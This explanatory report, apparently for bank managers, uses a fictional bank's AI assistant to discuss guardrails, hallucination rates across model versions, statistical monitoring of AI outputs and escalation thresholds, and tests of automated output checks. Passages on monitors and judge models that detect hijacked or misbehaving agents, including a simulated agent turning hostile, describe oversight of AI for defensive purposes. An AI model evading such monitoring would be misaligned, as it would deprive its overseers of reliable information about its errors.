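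Topic limits are the hardest to enforce because customers rarely use the bank's categories. Someone who writes "can you move my car payment until my new job starts?" hasn't mentioned hardship. A standing instruction works only if the model recognises the topic and then follows the instruction. The bank can add a separate classifier, a program that sorts messages by topic before they reach the model. This helps when the model fails to follow the instruction, but the classifier will miss some messages and, if it is also a language model, may share the model's weaknesses. A button in the app marked "I'm struggling to pay" sends customers straight to staff without involving the model, but it only helps those who press it. The bank should probably use all three.

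### Safety engineering and the word "guardrail"

Vendors often call all of these limits "guardrails". *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), written for IBM, uses the term for policies, technical controls and monitoring, and compares them to highway barriers. A highway barrier works regardless of what the driver intends. The refund cap is similar, but the instruction to refuse a topic works only if the model follows it. A manager who hears that the assistant "has guardrails" doesn't know which of these limits the bank has bought.

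John McDermid and colleagues at York object to the word. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announced their paper on the subject, asks whether the concept is over-simplistic and looks to safety engineering for more specific controls. Safety engineers rank controls in a hierarchy, preferring those that depend least on anyone behaving well. The version common in workplace safety has five steps, which the bank could apply like this:

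1. **Eliminate the hazard.** Don't let the model advise on hardship at all.
2. **Substitute something safer.** Let ordinary software supply the fee, so that the model never has to produce the number.
3. **Add engineering controls.** Cap refunds in the payments software.
4. **Add administrative controls.** Train staff and give them procedures. The model's standing instructions arguably belong here too, because they work only when followed.
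5. **Provide protective equipment.** A hard hat doesn't stop a brick from falling, but it reduces the injury. The bank's nearest equivalent is to correct wrong answers quickly and compensate the customers they harmed.

Organisations often start much further down the hierarchy, by adding filters to a finished model. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, filters appeal to engineers under time pressure because they require no retraining, can be updated separately, and one set can serve many uses. As a result, filters often become the main safety mechanism when they should be a backup. Under the hierarchy, the bank would first ask whether the model needs to do the task.

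McDermid and colleagues also distinguish between controls inside the model and controls outside it. The provider's safety training is inside, where the bank can't inspect or repair it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) explains that training can greatly reduce a robot's unwanted behaviour but puts no barrier between the model's decision and the robot's arm. If the training fails in a new situation, nothing else stops the movement. For the refund agent, the cap in the payments software is such a barrier.

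A control outside the model can still be unreliable. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the usual industrial arrangement, which combines checks on the input, the output and the agent's actions with repeated attempts to break the system. These layers catch many faults, but the evidence that they work is mostly empirical, and most come with no proof that they cover every case. By contrast, a programmer can state exactly what a cap prevents.

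The hierarchy ranks controls only by how well they reduce danger, which is a weakness because eliminating a use also eliminates its benefits. If the bank's hardship team answers only half of its calls, a cautious assistant might help more people than it harmed. The bank would need to compare those benefits and harms before permanently refusing the use.

### How well people judge what AI can do

Tiering requires managers to judge the consequences of an error, which they are well placed to do because they know the work. They are less well placed to judge which tasks the model does well.

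The best-known experiment on this used GPT-4, a model from 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The working paper came out in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026.

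One set of tasks involved developing and marketing a new product. On these tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher, according to the summary in Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The weaker half of the consultants improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the stronger half.

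The other task was a brand strategy case that the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4. The spreadsheet pointed to the wrong answer unless it was read alongside remarks in the interview notes. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 analysed the numbers correctly but missed the remarks, and many consultants followed its persuasive but wrong answer.

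Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this uneven pattern a "jagged frontier" because AI can do one task and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. The consultants were experienced, had an incentive to do well and were doing familiar kinds of work, yet many couldn't tell whether the AI could do the task. One case can't show how often this happens, particularly one chosen to make the model fail. But it gives a bank reason not to let each employee decide which tasks to use AI for, and not to assume that an hour of training will fix the problem.

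*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has passed the recorded performance of human experts on a broad range of well-defined tasks, but that people are still more reliable over long pieces of work and better at real novelty and at judging how sure to be. A list of unsuitable tasks written in 2023 would therefore forbid many uses that now work well. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), ambiguity affected the results of randomised trials more than complexity did. Gains were most consistent on structured tasks, while results on ambiguous ones varied with the user's skill and approach. For the bank, a long calculation with clear rules may be a better use of AI than a short email that requires tact.

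*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people also overestimate AI's benefits for easy work. It used 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as naming five Olympic medallists. Some participants predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take with and without AI, and others did the tasks while the researchers recorded their actual time and effort. A department that requests approval because AI "will save hours" should therefore time a few real cases first.

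*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to a jagged pattern once they have seen it, though it did not repeat the earlier consultants' study. The 577 participants, all US adults, saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

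The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because they make a tool seem unpredictable. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference too small to rule out chance. The number of failures did matter, with average bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, when it had failed half the time. That is a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write their own prompts, so some may have doubted their own skill more than the tool's. Even so, a bank that wants to know whether a model can do a task should count its errors on that task, since people who watch a demonstration may barely take the errors into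 account.

### Why approval belongs to a model version

Even a careful count applies only to the model the bank tested. How often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer matters a great deal to a bank, and this varies widely between current models.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes this measure in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields that include business, law and health. The firm calls it the hallucination rate and defines it as the share of wrong answers, as opposed to partial answers or none, among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not to half of all the questions in the test.

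Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. An approval worded only as "AI may answer questions about fees" would cover all of these models.

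A low guessing rate doesn't settle which model is best, because a model can avoid wrong answers by declining to answer. The firm's published scores imply roughly these results for every 1,000 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 580 | 45 | 375 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 790 | 120 | 90 |

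Claude Fable 5.2 gives the most correct answers, but it also gives about six times as many wrong answers as Argon. An analyst who checks every fact might prefer it. For customers who can't check the answers, the bank might prefer Argon, if it has enough staff to answer the questions Argon declines. Because the right choice depends on the use, the bank has to approve the model and the use together.

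Newer versions aren't always more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra both guess more than their predecessors, though on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. A model can also get worse at some tasks while its overall score rises. GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the firm's general index but lost 14 on a test of questions about software, where it was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts. A customer who is told about a fee but not the exemption from it is also missing a key fact.

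The rate can also depend on the model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high, so an administrator who raised the effort hoping for better answers could nearly triple it. The approval should therefore name the settings along with the model version, standing instructions, document collection and tools.

These figures come from a test in which models answer from memory, so the bank can't infer its own error rate from them. An assistant that reads the fee schedule before it answers should do better. The bank can't rely on the provider's number either. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed. OpenAI told the magazine that it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate. The bank's own test should include questions whose answers are missing from its documents,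 such as the fee for an account it doesn't offer, and count how often the assistant makes up an answer.

Retesting for every release would be a lot of work. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, and it cost about 17% less per task than Carbon, which would tempt a bank to switch. The bank can stay with an approved version until the provider retires it or a new one offers enough to justify the tests. The size of those tests can depend on the tier. For policy summaries, fifty questions and an afternoon may be enough. For the refund agent, the bank might run the new version alongside the old one for several weeks, with the new version unable to pay refunds, and compare their decisions.

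## The statistics of deciding when to intervene

Once an approved assistant is answering customers, the bank has to decide how much evidence of trouble justifies intervening. If it waits for certainty, customers keep getting wrong answers, but if it reacts to every alarm, it will repeatedly stop a service that works. The arithmetic below uses assumed figures, which a manager can replace. Of the assistant's 20,000 daily answers, 1% are faulty (the base rate). An output check flags 90% of the faulty answers (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones (its false alarm rate).

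### Why most alarms are false

On an ordinary day, 200 answers are faulty and 19,800 are sound. The check flags 180 of the faulty answers and 990 of the sound ones, or 1,170 in all. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are in fact faulty, is 180 ÷ 1,170, or about 15%. If only 0.1% of answers are faulty, the same check flags 18 faulty answers and 999 sound ones, and its precision falls below 2%. The general formula is:

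precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

Perfect recall would raise the bank's precision only from 15% to 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. In a similar comparison of detectors of AI-generated images, *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that an ensemble had 9.4 times the false alarm rate of a single detector. At a 1% base rate, the ensemble's precision was therefore 13%, against 57% for the single detector.

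A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless the bank knows the base rate behind it. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a detector averaged 95.5% precision on two datasets in which most or all items were real cases. On a third dataset, where only 10.5% were, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicts. The bank's assumed check isn't unusually weak. *StepShield* (2026) measured 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false alarm rate for a judge model that looks for misbehaving agents. About 60% of its alarms were true when 8.1% of the cases were faulty, but only 15% would be at the bank's 1% base rate.

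The false alarm rate can change too. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), three detectors flagged harmless but difficult cases more often than easy ones. If the bank's customers start asking harder questions, false alarms may rise even though the answers are still right.

A check with 15% precision is still useful for choosing what to read. Staff who read only the flagged answers, at a minute each, find 180 of the 200 faults in about 20 hours, 6% of the time needed to read everything. Blocking every flagged answer automatically is harder to justify, because 990 customers a day would get a stock reply instead of a correct answer.

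The share of answers flagged, 5.85% here, is also much higher than the fault rate. If the bank knows the check's error rates, it can work backwards:

fault rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

That gives (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to judge models and add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. That uncertainty matters a lot when faults are rare. If the true false alarm rate is 4.5%, the same 5.85% implies that 1.6% of answers are faulty, but if it is 5.5%, only 0.4% are. Staff would have to check about 7,300 sound answers to estimate the false alarm rate to within half a percentage point.

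### How many answers staff must read

Staff can estimate the fault rate by reading answers chosen at random. Suppose they read 300 and find no faults. If the true fault rate is p, the chance that all 300 are sound is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is 0.99%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When no faults are found, dividing 3 by the number of answers read gives approximately the same limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when an operation had no recorded complications.

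The 1% is an upper limit, so there could still be nearly 200 wrong answers a day even if a sample of 300 contains none. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the estimate even more pessimistic. If the bank divided its 300 answers into ten topics of 30, the limit for each topic would be about 10%. Averaging the ten limits would suggest that up to 10% of all answers could be wrong, although the full sample supports a limit of 1%.

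Detecting a change takes more reading. To tell a normal fault rate p₀ from a higher rate p₁, the approximate number of reviews is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (the test's "power"). For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives a sample of about 800 answers, in which the bank would expect 8 faults normally and 16 after the rise. Since faults come in whole numbers, the nearest practical rule is to raise an alarm at 13 or more, which gives a false alarm about 6% of the time and detects the rise about 81% of the time.

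| Fault rate rises from 1% to | Reviews needed | Days at 100 reviews a day | Faulty answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2,800 | 28 | 8,400 |
| 2% | 800 | 8 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 75 | 1 | 1,000 |

The bank can get more from its 100 daily reviews by choosing answers according to risk. About 15% of the 1,170 flagged answers are faulty, compared with about 0.1% of the 18,830 unflagged ones. Suppose staff read 50 answers from each group and find 8 faulty ones among the flagged answers and none among the unflagged. To estimate the overall fault rate, the bank weights each group's rate by its share of the day's answers: 5.85% × 16% + 94.15% × 0% ≈ 0.94%.

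With this split, detecting a rise to 2% would take about 220 reviews instead of 800, as long as the check's error rates stay the same. The bank would notice the rise in a little over two days, after about 900 faulty answers. In practice, the bank would need more than 220 reviews, because the approximation works badly when one group has almost no faults. One fault among the 110 unflagged answers would raise the estimate by nearly 0.9 percentage points.

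Pinterest has used risk-based sampling every day for over a year to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company favours items with many views and high risk scores, then corrects for each item's chance of selection. Every item has some chance of selection, however low its score. The bank should likewise always read some unflagged answers. Otherwise it would never see the 20 faults a day that its check misses, or any new kind of fault that the check can't recognise.

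A judge model that scores every answer can also replace some human reviews. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of a study that needs the precision of 200 human reviews. If the judge's scores explain 70% of the variation in human scores, 65 human reviews are enough when the judge scores 2,000 answers. The study still needs at least 60 human reviews, however many more answers the judge scores.

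The saving is much smaller for rare faults. The bank's check explains only about 13% of the variation in whether answers are faulty, so Kim's method would save at most 13% of the reviews if staff picked answers at random. In Kim's examples, where human scores vary equally in every group, uneven sampling saves at most a further 12.9%. But the bank's faults are concentrated among the flagged answers, which is why reading more of those saves so much.

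### What happens when the bank looks every day

The 800-review test assumes that the bank looks at the results once. If it runs twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, even if nothing has changed. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem. They are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains, so a manager who keeps looking until the figures seem bad can't rely on them.

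*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this kind of repeated checking on a judge model's scores. A test at the 5% significance level, rerun after every new observation, gave false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one data set and 67% in the other.

A control chart is a simple remedy that factories have used since the 1920s. It raises an alarm when a daily figure falls outside limits based on normal days, usually three standard deviations from the average. With 100 reviews a day, the bank would normally find about one fault a day, with a standard deviation of about one, so it would raise an alarm at four or more faults. It would then get a false alarm about once every 54 days. If the fault rate doubled, the chart would take seven days on average to raise an alarm.

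A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, detects a run of slightly bad days that wouldn't trigger a control chart. In the form given in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), the bank adds each day's faults to a running total and subtracts the normal number plus a small allowance. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. Suppose the normal number is 1, the allowance is 0.5, and reviewers find 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3 faults over six days. No day reaches four, but the running total goes 0.5, 2, 2.5, 4, 4.5, 6. With an alarm level of 5, the bank would act on the sixth day. The bank can choose the alarm level by simulating normal days and seeing how often each level gives a false alarm.

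Some newer tests remain valid however often the bank checks the results. They treat monitoring as a bet against the claim that only 1% of answers are faulty. The bank starts with an imaginary £1, doubles it for each faulty answer and multiplies it by 0.98 ÷ 0.99 for each sound one. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 ÷ 0.99) = 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches £20 to at most 1 in 20. If it reaches £20, the bank can reject the claim, even if it did not choose the number of reviews in advance. If the true fault rate is 2%, reaching £20 takes roughly 850 reviews on average.

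After months of normal service, though, the imaginary money has dwindled to almost nothing, so the bet would take a long time to recover when faults rose. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that starts a new bet at every observation and raises an alarm when their combined value passes a threshold. With a threshold of £10,000, false alarms would be at least 10,000 reviews apart on average, or 100 days at the rate the bank reviews outputs.

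Zhou and colleagues also had software revise its guess about what had changed as new text arrived, since nobody can list every possible change in advance. They tried this on clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known model update. Their adaptive monitors detected the update sooner than monitors with a fixed measure. Many of the rheumatologists who used the scribe thought the update had improved the notes. After an alarm of this kind, the bank should therefore read some answers before it considers suspending anything.

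The bank could also monitor the daily number of flagged answers, which takes no staff time. If the fault rate doubled to 2%, flags would rise from 1,170 to 1,340 a day. The daily count has a standard deviation of about 33 if answers are independent, so the bank would notice the increase within a day. But a rise in the false alarm rate from 5% to 5.9% would produce about the same count, which could happen if the provider updated the judge model behind the check.

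To separate the two explanations, Li has the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of 200 human-scored answers, called anchors, alongside live answers. Because the anchors never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one data set and 50 of 60 on the other, typically after about 500 answers. A carefully calibrated test related to CUSUM detected it in only 8% and 40% of runs.

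All of these methods need a definition of normal. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated groups of agents that learned from one another. Fixed limits gave repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Limits that moved with recent behaviour avoided this and caught an agent that suddenly turned hostile, but largely missed one that turned gradually. If the bank redefined normal every month, its fault rate could rise from 1% to 3% over a year without triggering an alarm. The bank could use moving limits to spot sudden changes and keep a fixed ceiling on the fault rate that only a named manager may raise.

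### When an answer is worth holding

The bank can decide whether to hold a particular answer for review by comparing costs. Let p be the chance that the answer is faulty, L the loss if a faulty answer reaches the customer, c the cost of a review and r the share of faults that reviewers catch. Sending the answer unread costs p × L on average. Holding it costs c, plus p × (1 − r) × L for the faults that reviewers miss. Holding is therefore cheaper when:

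p × r × L > c

Suppose a review costs £1, reviewers catch 80% of faults and a wrong fee answer costs £50. A flagged answer has a 15.4% chance of being faulty, so reviewing it saves an average of 0.154 × 0.8 × £50, or about £6, which is more than the review costs. An unflagged answer has a 0.1% chance, so a review would save only about 4p and the bank should send the answer without one. Reviewing all 1,170 flagged answers in a day costs £1,170 and prevents 144 faults that would have cost £7,200. If the base rate of faults fell to 0.1%, a flagged answer would have only a 1.8% chance of being faulty. Reviewing it would save an average of 71p, less than the £1 cost, so the bank should send it even though it was flagged.

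The £1 should include the cost of making a customer wait. Reviewers can also damage sound answers, so the bank should record those mistakes and add their expected cost to c. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends separate counts of the errors reviewers catch, the errors they accept and the sound outputs they needlessly change.

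If reviewers catch every fault, r is 1 and the rule becomes p > c ÷ L. This is Chow's rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow developed in 1957 and 1970 for pattern-recognition machines that could decline to give an answer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the equivalent rule for language models, under which a model should escalate an answer when its chance of being correct falls below 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost). With perfect reviewers, the bank should hold answers that have more than a 2% chance of a fault. The threshold rises to 2.5% if reviewers catch 80% of faults and to 10% if they catch 20%, because a review that is less likely to find a fault is worth less.

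The threshold also has to change with the stakes, as *Removable Defects* (2026) argues. If a wrong answer about financial hardship costs £5,000, the threshold falls to 0.025%. A fault rate of 1% is above that threshold, so every such answer would need review, which supports the bank's decision to pass these questions to staff.

Chow's rule gives the lowest cost only if the estimates of p are accurate, so *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) corrects an agent's confidence scores before applying the rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that eight models, now superseded, overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested. The models also escalated at very different points when given the same evidence about accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated more often than not once accuracy fell below about 53%, and GPT-5-nano once it fell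 below 91%. The bank would do better to estimate p from past answers, by grouping them by the check's score and taking the share in each group that reviewers found faulty.

In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), cost-based rules beat both handling every ticket automatically and passing every ticket to staff in 14 of 16 cost settings. The result depends on which losses the organisation counts. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) sets the cost of reviewing a content-moderation decision at about 64% of the cost of an error, so a decision would need roughly a 64% chance of being wrong to justify a perfect review. The paper bases the error cost on the business lost when users leave, so a bank that used the same measure would leave out the harm to customers who were misled but stayed.

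If the bank can review only 500 of its 1,170 flagged answers, it should start with those where a review saves the most per pound spent. Suppose a fee answer has a 30% chance of a fault that would cost £10, and a fraud answer has a 5% chance of one that would cost £500. Reviewing the fee answer saves £2.40 on average and reviewing the fraud answer saves £20, so the bank should review the fraud answer first, even though it is less likely to be wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) also ranks answers by whether a reviewer could fix the fault, because finding an error that nobody can correct in time saves little.

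### A ladder of responses

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists several possible responses to an alarm, from an audit to suspending a feature. The bank can rank its own responses by severity and agree the triggers before launch.

| Response | Trigger at the bank |
|---|---|
| Log the answer | None, because the bank logs every answer |
| Warn the owner | More than 1,270 flags in a day (three standard deviations above normal), or a CUSUM alarm |
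| Hold the answer | p × r × L is greater than c |
| Narrow the use | The fault rate in one topic passes that topic's limit |
| Suspend the use | Faults cost more than the fallback, or one severe event occurs |
| Shut off the whole system | A severe event has a cause that may affect every use, or the logs and checks stop working |

After a warning, the owner first has to rule out a measurement error. When Pinterest's measure jumps, Dobi and colleagues have the language model relabel the same items and have experts check those that affect the result most. They distrust sudden rises because labelling mistakes mostly push the measure up when violations are rare.

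To narrow a use soon enough, the bank has to monitor each topic separately. In one of Li's simulations, quality fell in only one topic, and a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when an expensive judge scored 30% of answers, but separate monitors did. Ten monitors also create ten chances of a false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold. One simple method is to divide the acceptable overall false alarm rate by ten.

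The fault rate that should trigger suspension depends on the cost of the fallback. Replacing the assistant would take 250 clerks at £120 a day each, or £30,000 a day. If each faulty answer that reaches a customer costs £50, the assistant's faults cost as much as the clerks when 600 of its 20,000 daily answers are faulty, or 3%. If the clerks also got 1% of answers wrong, the break-even rate would be 4%. The bank might therefore keep the assistant running at a 2% fault rate while staff look for the cause of the faults.

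One severe event can justify stopping even though it barely affects the average. Suppose the assistant shows a customer someone else's account records, which costs the bank £500,000. In 20,000 answers, this adds only 0.005 percentage points to the day's fault rate, but it raises the estimated chance of another leak. Say the bank had thought there was a 1% chance that the system had a defect that would leak records on one day in ten. Without the defect, it would leak them on one day in 10,000. Before the event, the expected loss from leaks was about £550 a day.

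After the leak, the bank multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the chance of a leak if that explanation is true. This gives 0.01 × 0.1 for the defect and 0.99 × 0.0001 for bad luck. The defect is about ten times as likely, so its probability rises from 1% to 91%. The chance of another leak tomorrow is now about 9%, which makes the expected loss £45,500. The clerks would cost less than that, so stopping is cheaper until someone finds the cause. The figures are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever an event is far more likely under a lasting defect than under bad luck.

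The bank can use the same reasoning in its acceptance rules. Lonkar proposes separate limits for critical errors, such as a wrong amount or account number, so that good results elsewhere can't offset them. Each limit applies to the upper end of the confidence interval, so a small sample with no critical errors may still fail.

### Where the calculations fail

The bank will rarely know L, especially when the customers who suffer the loss don't complain. But it can calculate how large the loss would have to be to change the decision. For a flagged answer with a 15.4% chance of a fault, a £1 review is worthwhile if the loss exceeds about £8. Managers who disagree about whether a wrong fee answer costs £20 or £200 can still agree to hold the answer for review, because both estimates are above £8.

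Dependent errors are harder to handle because the formulas treat each answer as a separate piece of evidence. One outdated fee schedule can cause hundreds of similar mistakes in a morning. If reviewers read ten answers from each conversation and the correlation between faults in the same conversation is 0.5, 800 reviewed answers give only about as much information as 145 independent ones. Reading one answer per conversation helps, but errors in different conversations can still share a cause, such as the fee schedule. Checks can also miss the same faults. If two checks each have 90% recall, together they catch 99% of faults when their misses are independent, but only 90% when they miss the same ones.

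Sampling is impractical for measuring the risk of very rare catastrophes. If one answer in a million causes a disaster, the bank can expect one about every 50 days. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, staff would have to read 3 million answers without finding a disaster, which is everything the assistant writes in 150 days. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient way to estimate such risks, which concentrates computing time on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. The method relies on the model's internal signals, so a bank that rents its model over the internet generally can't use it. The method also can't predict which questions customers will ask.

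Average loss is a poor guide to these events in any case. The rule p × r × L treats a thousand losses of £50 the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £50 million, but the second could threaten the bank's survival. For harms of that size, the bank needs limits that take effect before any alarm, such as software that can't fetch another customer's records.

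## Controlled tests of automated output checks

The calculations for the fictional bank assumed a check that catches 90% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. In controlled tests, the rates for real checks vary widely around those figures, depending on the method and the kind of fault.

Suppose the customer who asked about her £12 charge gets this reply: "The £12 was an unarranged overdraft fee. You can claim it back within 60 days." The bank's fee schedule allows 30 days for overdraft fees and 60 days for disputed card payments, so the 60-day deadline is wrong. Six kinds of check would treat this reply differently.

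| Check | What it does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | Looks for each number in the fee schedule | Passes the answer, because "60 days" appears under card disputes |
| Trained classifier | Scores the text for categories such as hate or violence | Passes it |
| Grounding check | Compares each claim with the retrieved passages | Flags it if the search found the passage on overdraft fees |
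| Confidence estimate | Asks the model again and measures how much the answers vary | Flags it only if some of the new answers differ |
| Judge model | Applies written criteria to the question, documents and answer | Probably flags it if the criteria cover time limits |
| Rule engine | Compares an agent's proposed action with the bank's records | Ignores the text, but blocks a refund on day 45 |

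### Pattern rules and trained classifiers

Pattern rules are ordinary software that searches for fixed forms, such as an account number or a banned phrase. They cost almost nothing, run almost instantly and always give the same result for the same text. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), from the vendor FlowX, describes a more elaborate version that extracts values from an answer, looks for exact or near matches in the source and checks the arithmetic. This would catch a £15 fee that appears nowhere in the schedule. Matching alone can't catch a real number attached to the wrong rule, so the method can't guarantee zero hallucination, despite the paper's title.

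A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes the main commercial classifier services. OpenAI's service uses categories such as hate and violence, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety also assigns a severity level. None of these categories covers a wrong refund deadline, so a bank's assistant could still misinform customers even if the service stops it from insulting them.

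Classifiers have also done poorly on rules closer to compliance work. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several on 27 categories of cases based on the EU AI Act. Their average F1 scores ranged from 0.13 for the first version of Meta's Llama Guard to 0.51 for the open-source tool LLM Guard. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect check scores 1. A check that flagged everything would score 0.67 on a set in which half the cases were violations.

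*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) found a similar gap using data from four red-teaming events, in which people try to provoke bad output. One likely reason is that a deployer can rewrite a classifier's instructions to describe financial risks, but the classifier was still trained on its original categories. The test's topics resemble the bank's, but its mix of messages differs because most customers aren't trying to make the assistant fail.

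A check can also get a high detection score by flagging too much. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which covers checks on text, images and other media, one small model scored 80.3 for safety but 34.5 for usefulness because it classified many harmless requests as harmful. Two of the three best performers in that test were general-purpose models with no special training as checks. A bank should therefore try an ordinary model before it pays for a dedicated product. *BELLS-O* (2026) compares commercial services such as Azure AI Content Safety and Lakera Guard with open classifiers and general models such as GPT-5.4.

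### Grounding checks

A grounding check splits an answer into claims and looks in the retrieved documents for support for each one. The passage on overdraft fees supports the first of the sample answer's two claims and contradicts the second. But if the search had returned only the passage on card disputes, the check might have found support for the 60 days in the second claim.

Many tests use RAGTruth, a collection of real model responses in which people marked every unsupported passage. Its 2,700 test responses answer questions, summarise text or describe data. These tasks resemble office work, but the responses come from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, whose mistakes may differ from those of current models.

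Detectors' scores depend heavily on how the errors were produced. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on four data sets. On HaluEval, an older set in which a model wrote the faulty answers on request, every detector had an F1 above 0.8 and one reached 0.996. On errors that models had made naturally, no detector reached 0.7. HaluEval results quoted by a vendor therefore come from an easier test than detecting natural errors.

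The checks performed worse on long documents. On one data set, F1 fell by 0.09 to 0.23 when the context exceeded 5,000 characters, or about two pages. A bank's terms and conditions are usually much longer, so the bank would do better to give the check a few relevant passages than the whole document.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that one detector found 85.8% of the unsupported claims, but its precision was 40.1%, so about six in ten of the claims it flagged were false alarms. The system then rewrites flagged claims, so most of its repairs are to text that didn't need them. An earlier step, which selects answers for repair, missed 203 answers that people had marked as faulty. All the results come from a single benchmark, and the precision would probably be lower at the bank, where faults are rare.

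Published delay figures are hard to compare. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes detectors that read a second model's internal signals while that model processes the answer. Some of the timings for rival methods come from different chips, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Running two detectors side by side also took 1.33 times as long as the slower one should have needed alone. The bank would have to time any combination on its own equipment.

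### Confidence estimates

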